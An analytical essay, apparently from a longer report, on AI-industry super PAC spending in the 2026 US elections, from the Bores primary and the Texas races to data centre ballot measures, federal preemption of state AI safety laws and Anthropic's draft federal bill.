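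### The Bores race

On 23 June 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district chose a candidate to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the winner was almost sure of the seat. Micah Lasher, a state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote. Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, came second with about 35 percent.

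Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, began advertising against Bores in December, half a year before the vote, and the network spent $8.1 million in total to defeat him. In response, Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, he said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

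By the end, groups that favour safety rules had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Press reports give very different totals because they count different groups. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counted three AI-focused groups that backed Bores, using figures from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted only the Public First network. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, added both sides' spending together.

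| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $8 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | NOTUS |
| About $13 million | Public First, for Bores | NOTUS |
| About $15 million | Public First, for Bores | Stan |
| Nearly $19 million | Three AI-focused groups, for Bores | Arizona Capitol Times |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First together | Sledge |
| $27 million | All AI groups, for and against Bores | Rogelberg |
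| $10 million | A group backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | NOTUS |

Most of these figures agree when the groups are counted separately. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First, which matches what NOTUS reported. The remaining $6 million or so of the $19 million came from allied groups, probably including Larsen's. Stan's $15 million is harder to reconcile with the others, though it may include one of those allies.

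It is less clear how much of this was Anthropic's money. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, according to Koltai. WYSU (2026) reported that when Anthropic gave the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, so it could have paid for the whole Bores campaign without Anthropic. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for educational work can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Outsiders can't check,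 because Public First Action does not publish its donors.

### What the advertisements said about him

In January, Think Big spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir. The ad claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, and "powering their deportations", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

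An earlier article in City & State (2026) found that Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, and that by the time he left he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. Palantir had a contract with ICE during those years. Bores said he never worked on it and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he worked on. His campaign sent the super PAC and the television stations letters demanding that they stop running the advertisement. The advertisement was right about his employer, but City & State reported no evidence that he had personally built or sold anything for ICE.

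The claim had nothing to do with AI regulation. Josh Vlasto, who helps run both Leading the Future and Think Big, raised that subject when City & State asked him about the letter, accusing Bores of pushing a law that would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". Once again the network discussed AI with a journalist but campaigned on a different issue. The choice was understandable, since Manhattan Democrats were furious about President Trump's deportations. It also exposed the network to a charge of hypocrisy, because a co-founder of Palantir had given money to its Republican affiliate.

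### Whether the attack worked

Bores lost by about four points, so the race would have been a tie if two voters in every hundred had switched from Lasher to him. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can change votes in primaries, so an effect of that size is plausible, and Leading the Future may have decided the result.

The super PAC's critics think it helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that the backlash lifted Bores to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Piper (2026) made a similar case the day before the vote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* and argued that the cryptocurrency industry's methods don't work for AI.

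On balance, the campaign against Bores probably helped him. It is hard to believe that he would have attracted $19 million or national coverage if nobody had attacked him. His low early polls are weaker evidence, because a state legislator in a field of nearly a dozen usually starts low. Lasher also had strong advantages unrelated to AI, including the support of Nadler and the governor and $10 million from the Bloomberg-backed group. Rogelberg noted that Lasher had been expected to win.

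The result also didn't measure what voters think of AI laws, because a voter who wanted strict rules could choose either Lasher or Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores.

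Before the vote, Carson had prepared for this outcome by calling Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and adding, "We win either way." That was true of the policy, but he had spent $13 million to elect the other candidate. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that Public First had wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. In an article reposted by Encode AI, he dismissed the other side's explanations, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Leading the Future got the defeat it had paid for, but when asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

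### Choosing allies in Texas

In Texas, Leading the Future spent money to elect allies. Its advertisement for Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and promised to "defeat China". Neither this advertisement nor the one about Bores and ICE explicitly mentioned AI. The Gober advertisement flattered a Republican by linking him to Trump, while the Bores advertisement damaged a Democrat by linking him to Trump's immigration policy.

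Gober was running for an open seat. The Texas Tribune reported that the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, paid for nearly half of all advertising on his behalf in the primary and had spent about $747,000 in all by late February. He won the nomination, as did Jessica Steinmann, another Republican, whom the group supported with about $511,000. Her advertisement came a little closer to the subject of AI, promising to "promote and advance American innovation".

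Money has a large effect in a crowded primary for an open seat, because few voters know the candidates and none has the advantage of incumbency. Gober may well owe his nomination partly to American Mission. But he and Steinmann already favoured the industry, so the group did not have to persuade them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," said Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin. He added that new members may have little influence on policy, and that much depends on which party holds the majority.

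The rival network chose candidates less consistently. Its Republican arm spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a candidate for another Texas seat. Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI, but Mealer favoured "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to turning Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws deemed too burdensome.

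A CNBC report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu credited the Leading the Future network with wins in 25 of 28 primaries and the Public First network with wins in 10 of 11, with Bores the only loss. These win rates, 89 and 91 percent, mean little without knowing how many of the winners needed help. Leading the Future would have the same record if it had backed 25 certain winners and lost three close contests.

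Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were expected to be competitive. She calls this backing the winners: a super PAC gives small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friends and improves its success rate.

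### Holding back in the general election

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, Stan reported from White's tracker. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of that, about $10 million of it in the general election, which leaves nearly $28 million for the primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries together, so Public First spent about $23 million. Public First had spent another $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, bringing its total to roughly $24 million. That is close to the $24.3 million that Koltai found Public First Action had passed to its three super PACs. Smaller groups spent the remaining $17 million or so of the $79 million.

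Sledge's finding that only 5 percent of direct spending had gone to contested general election races also dates from late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes his analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election. Of that, 31 percent, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive races, all of it to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The two networks had by then spent about $59 million since the primaries began. Five percent of that is about $3 million, so the spending for Graham makes up most of the contested-race total. The final share must have been somewhat higher, because spending continued until election day.

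Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that studies campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A spokesman for Public First said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving. Greg Brockman's withdrawal of his second $25 million supported the claim about backers, but Public First's network had also spent almost nothing on the general election.

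Part of the decline has a more ordinary explanation. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary is where money can affect who holds them. A network that wants allies in both parties also takes a risk when it helps one party beat the other in November. But this can't explain why Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Fear of a backlash probably contributed, and so did the lack of new large donations, which would make any group save for the next election.

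### South Carolina and the other results

Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White's count the morning after the election was nearly $4.1 million, including spending on a primary runoff. By either count, it was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive November race.

White listed the outcomes of the closest races in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Those with substantial AI money included:

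| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
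| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican |

Guardrails Alliance wants stronger AI rules, and White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. The side backed by AI money won in Colorado and Nebraska and lost in four other races, while in North Carolina AI money backed both sides. The candidates' party predicts the results much better than AI money does. Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the Republican's opponent was an independent. Democrats also took control of Congress, Chow reported, and most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost.

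Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This goes too far, because its own candidate in Alabama also lost, and nobody would call that a blow against AI safety laws. White's overall figures, $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side, are also weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of the losses was cryptocurrency money spent on one Ohio Senate race.

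One advertisement in Kansas did address AI regulation. In it, Alliance for a Better Future praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the group supported lost his Senate seat, but the group had spent only about $81,000 on the statewide race, too little to tell whether the message worked.

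Voters may object to the money more than to the message. In a Data for Progress survey of just over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be put off a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and people are more willing to condemn a hypothetical donor than to abandon a candidate they like. Few voters would have known about the help anyway, because although advertisements have to name their sponsors, "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy" don't sound like AI companies.

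### The Delaware companies

The names of the people who made the advertisements are even harder to find. In May, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. Think Big had sent 96.8 percent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the Campaign Legal Center found no clients outside the Leading the Future network.

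The super PACs reported paying these companies for television production, text messages, consulting and banking fees. According to the complaint, no new firm could plausibly supply all of this, and the companies only passed the money on to the real suppliers, whom the law requires a super PAC to name. By late October the payments had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, together about as much as the network spent on all its candidates.

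Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission can't settle the matter for now because it has too few members to act on complaints. If the allegation is correct, the donors to the super PACs are still public, but the pollsters, consultants and advertising firms are not, so outsiders can't tell how much the network spent on testing messages before it decided to talk about ICE and China.

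The complaint's total of over $125 million for the network's donations seems to include the same $50 million twice, once under Andreessen Horowitz's name and once under its founders' names. This double counting may also explain the figure in Koltai's article.

### Data centres on the ballot

Local voters gave the industry a much clearer defeat on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction. The industry lost 40 of them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

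Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that voters in Piqua, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned all data centres. Others, such as Defiance, banned those using more than 25 megawatts, far less than the largest AI data centres need. Ohio was also one of the first three states where Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, had started its campaign for data centres in August. The campaign may have been aimed at other decisions, but it plainly did not win over most Ohioans. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of them favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

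These votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI safety laws, though. Trapnell found that voters worried about water, noise and land, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, pointed to electricity costs and local control. Someone in Piqua could vote for the ban because of her electricity bill and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should publish its safety tests. She might want AI companies to advance as fast as possible, as long as they build somewhere else. Likewise, a voter in Manhattan who wants strict testing may not object to a data centre in Ohio.

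The places that voted weren't typical either. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have organised, and more than two-thirds of these measures were in two states. A national vote on data centres would probably be closer than 40 to 1.

AI itself still mattered little to most voters. Rogelberg reported that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other, but only to 29th place. Data centres affect elections because they tie AI to bills and land, which voters already cared about. Testing requirements for chatbots have no such local effect, so getting people to vote on them would take more work.

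The measures count against one version of the claim that AI regulation slows progress, in which slowing the industry is reason enough to reject a rule. Voters in at least five Ohio towns evidently did not think so. They chose outright bans on data centres, which only slow the industry and do not try to steer what companies use the computers for, even though construction can bring jobs and tax revenue. Elsewhere voters backed milder measures, such as size limits and moratoriums.

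### Frightening other legislators

The most worrying use of the money may be to influence politicians rather than voters. White argued before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI laws, and that the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates". In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said the winning side would use its victories to warn or encourage those candidates. Kovacevich, who comes from the industry's side, described the strategy similarly. Leading the Future wanted politicians to learn that they would become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support.

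On this view, spending $8 million against one candidate is a cheap way to influence thousands of other politicians. Leading the Future's entire spending on candidates would have paid for only four campaigns of that size, and the United States has 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators, so any one of them is very unlikely to be the next target. But losing a career is bad enough that even a small risk may persuade a politician to leave AI to somebody else. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably at least listen to the industry, and "may be afraid of making them angry".

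Deterrence is also the hardest effect to observe, because it leads to bills not being introduced, and a legislator who drops an idea for fear of a super PAC has no reason to say so. Bores warned before the primary that the spending would scare off other legislators, and said afterwards that it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both statements serve his interests, since the first helped him raise money and the second makes his defeat look useful.

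The visible evidence mostly suggests that the industry's money is not deterring politicians from challenging it. Lasher kept his position on AI after seeing what happened to his colleague. In the same round of primaries, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his state Senate race after months of openly defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He also made the industry's money an issue in his campaign. Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic".

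However, Lasher and Fiefia had both already taken a public stand. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and would have looked weak if he had backed away from it, while Fiefia's reputation rested on his defiance. Their cases are therefore little evidence about the legislators most open to intimidation, those who have never said anything about AI. In addition, the pressure on Fiefia that Axios described came from the White House, so it can't be compared directly with a hostile advertising campaign.

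Fairshake's experience suggests that fear of a super PAC depends on its recent results. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for ending the Senate career of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and White thinks much of its leverage in Congress came from the fear this caused. Brown won a seat back in 2026 despite the $64 million against him. Leading the Future never had a comparable victory. Its most famous target became much better known and lost narrowly to a man who agreed with him about AI. It also faces a rich rival that promises to defend the people it attacks, which Fairshake did not face in 2024.

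The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide a better test of whether super PACs have scared legislators away from sponsoring AI safety bills. Researchers could count how many legislators sponsor such bills among those who face a serious primary challenge and among those who don't. If the super PACs have had this effect, the number should fall mainly in the first group. Researchers would have to account for the public's growing hostility to the industry, which gives the same legislators a reason to sponsor more bills.

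## The fight in Washington over state AI laws

If Congress overrides state AI laws, the industry doesn't need to frighten state legislators one at a time. Its allies in Washington have argued for preemption by claiming that regulation slows progress, and they have done so far more openly than Leading the Future's advertisements did.

### What the state laws require

California's legislature passed the most ambitious of the state bills, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, pay for yearly outside audits, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, which made Hinton wonder whether the companies had "got to" him. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public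 false confidence about smaller ones.

SB 1047's successor, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Its two main duties are to publish safety and security protocols and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before passing the bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

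New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the terms of New York's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Bill | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Ability to shut a model down, yearly audits, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
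| SB 53, California | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar disclosures, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

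None of the three surviving laws makes a developer wait for a state's approval before it releases a model. The laws also conflict very little, so a frontier developer can obey all three. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and no state forbids the audits that Illinois requires. Definitions and forms do differ, which means extra work for lawyers.

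These laws are a small part of what states have done about AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states, up from 31 in 2024, adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025. Many of the measures deal with narrower matters, such as faked images or the government's own use of AI. The White House has preferred to cite the more than 1,000 bills that legislators have introduced, which makes the patchwork of state laws look about ten times as large.

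### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate changed the ban to apply only to states that chose to take a share of $500 million for deploying AI.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a short summary of the plan, contains nearly all of the argument that AI regulation slows progress. The committee asked whether the country would embrace innovation or "adopt the command-and-control policies of Europe". It quoted Vice President J.D. Vance's warning that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". It added that America risked losing its lead to China unless Congress acted soon. The committee conceded that AI would "undoubtedly bring challenges",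 but it didn't name any or mention what the state laws were meant to prevent. The oil industry's economists had also left out the harms that regulation was meant to prevent.

The committee stressed that the pause was voluntary, since a state could refuse the money. But $500 million is an average of $10 million per state, and California spends more than $300 billion a year. If that were all a state lost by refusing, the states that most wanted AI laws would have kept them, and the patchwork of state laws would have survived. Opponents feared that the wording also put states' shares of a $42 billion broadband programme at risk, which would have made the pause effective but much less voluntary.

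They also warned that the ban would reach well beyond AI safety laws. According to one paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, presumably from its Democratic minority, the ban would stop states from enforcing traffic laws against self-driving cars and families from suing when an AI system caused a death. This was the most alarming reading of the ban, because the House text exempted some laws that treat AI like any other technology, but courts would have had to decide which laws were exempt.

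On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote was a clear rejection, as Hung (2026) wrote in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise with the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz, that would have halved it to five years. She abandoned the compromise the day before the vote. That left the moratorium with no chance of passing, and senators who had supported it, including Cruz, voted to remove it.

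Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. That bill needed 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate, whereas a budget bill can pass with a simple majority. LawAI, a legal research group, calculated that a moratorium would need the support of seven Democratic senators, and thought the attempt unlikely to succeed. Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill.

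### The executive order, Colorado and Utah

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order declaring that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He used it to create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, tell the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threaten to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

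The task force won its first case within five months. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. By June the legislature had advanced a narrower replacement.

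Because Colorado gave way immediately, the case offers little evidence of whether the government's legal arguments would have held up at trial. The state already had doubts about the law, which its governor voiced when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may have hastened a retreat that was coming anyway.

In Utah the White House relied on persuasion. In February 2026 it told legislators that it opposed a transparency bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who later won his state Senate race, and that no amendment could fix it. The bill would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It could hardly have slowed them down, since much of it overlapped with California's existing requirements and a company can publish its California safety plan in Utah at little cost. The White House had more reason to worry about the precedent, because a Republican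 state with its own AI law would make it harder to blame such laws on liberals.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

US law requires companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies to report their lobbying spending each quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, up from $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic in 2024. Meta, which also develops AI models, reported about $26 million for 2025, but it lobbies on many other subjects, and its reports don't show how much it spent on AI lobbying.

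These sums are small compared with spending on the 2026 elections. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending less on lobbying in all of 2025 than Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in a single primary. The reports leave out advertising, work in state capitals, and most advice from people who don't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist, so total spending to influence AI policy is higher.

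The lobbying totals are also a flawed measure of the industry's resistance to regulation, because they include some money spent defending regulation. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the 2025 moratorium, which irritated the White House. Hinton's "powerful lobby" was therefore divided on the most important vote Congress had taken on AI regulation.

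### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years and, unlike the moratorium, replace them with federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The rules would apply to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million, which would have to publish safety reports before releasing new models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* adds that licensed independent auditors would examine each laboratory every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

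LawAI described the draft as a real compromise, in which Obernolte accepted consequential federal rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption. One safety group still told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

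In the Senate, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, worked on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft gave AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

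One obstacle was President Trump, who had urged Congress to supersede state rules but in September still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Those positions are hard to reconcile because a bill that removes state laws needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats want federal rules in exchange.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these bills. Bills still unpassed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard. A federal standard would need agreement from both parties, since Senate Republicans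 can filibuster a bill and Trump can veto it.

### The case for one national standard

A frontier developer sells the same model in all 50 states. If California requires changes to it, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. The Senate Commerce Committee made this argument in its summary, objecting that one state could end up writing the AI rules for all the others. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, gave the argument a constitutional basis in testimony to a House subcommittee. He said the founders replaced their first constitution, under which the states had far more independence, and gave Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states.

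The federal government is also better placed to judge the worst dangers. Deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes secret knowledge of such weapons, which no state agency has. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under voluntary agreements.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, told Reason that 50 state transparency laws could "actually make models less legible". If each state defined an incident differently, a researcher trying to find out whether incidents are becoming more common would have 50 sets of figures that don't match. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, argued in 2025 that states would go beyond transparency to audits and liability, and Illinois has since required audits.

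A national law could be strict. Congress could take the strictest provision from each state and apply it nationally, and people in the 47 states without a frontier law would be better protected than they are now.

Two of the arguments for a national standard are hard to reconcile, though. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as the complaint about California assumes, they are in practice following one national standard, and the patchwork of state laws makes little difference to them. The claim that state laws burden start-ups may be true of laws like Colorado's, which cover businesses that merely use AI, but the FRONTIER Act would mainly override laws on frontier AI, which put their main duties on very large companies. The federal government's expertise is a much better reason to override those frontier AI laws.

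### What preemption would leave in place

The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier preemption laws and found that Congress rarely overrides state law without a federal replacement. Differences between states have not usually been enough reason for it to do so.

The Carnegie Endowment also found that federal rules tend to pass when supporters of regulation can find an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal law. State laws therefore give companies a reason to negotiate. If Congress suspends those laws first and promises to write a national standard later, the companies have what they want and no further reason to agree to a standard. Even those who would prefer federal rules have grounds to insist that the suspension and the standard come in the same bill.

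A ten-year gap would be especially long in a field that nobody can predict far ahead, as Hinton told the Canadian senators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a uniform federal standard, but he said his company had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

State legislators who opposed the Great American AI Act cited the example of social media, as Hinton often does. They wrote in an open letter that letting Silicon Valley "write its own rulebook" had left the industry unaccountable, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Another opponent of the draft predicted that technology companies would cite its broad wording in court to challenge state laws that Congress had not meant to override.

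In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg proposed that Congress set a minimum standard for dangers such as threats to national security, and let states go further. He thinks 50 legislatures working independently will find solutions that a single regulator would miss. This is convincing for the use of AI in hiring or schools, where states can try different rules and compare the results. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because states would have no results to compare until one happened. It would also be hard to win companies' support for such a law, since they would gain little from it if states could keep adding their own rules above the federal minimum.

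### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. At the time, Amodei called for regulation modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many safety advocates thought the bill fell far short of what the company had asked for.

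The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the laboratories and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

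To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was "viscerally angry" about the bill. Calvin noted that it didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market.

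The word "imminent" could matter even more. Suppose an evaluator finds a 5 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within the next two years. The expected death toll is 500, ten times the bill's threshold, yet a judge could reasonably decide that the risk isn't imminent. An aviation regulator wouldn't certify an aircraft with those odds. In aviation, the manufacturer must show that its design is safe, whereas Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government.

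The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. His worry has a precedent in credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose securities they grade and gave their best grades to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

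Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 while leaving states free to protect children. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would give Commerce no power to define what counts as a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on laboratory security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

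### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated the company's June proposals for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise that part. He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic also conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough".

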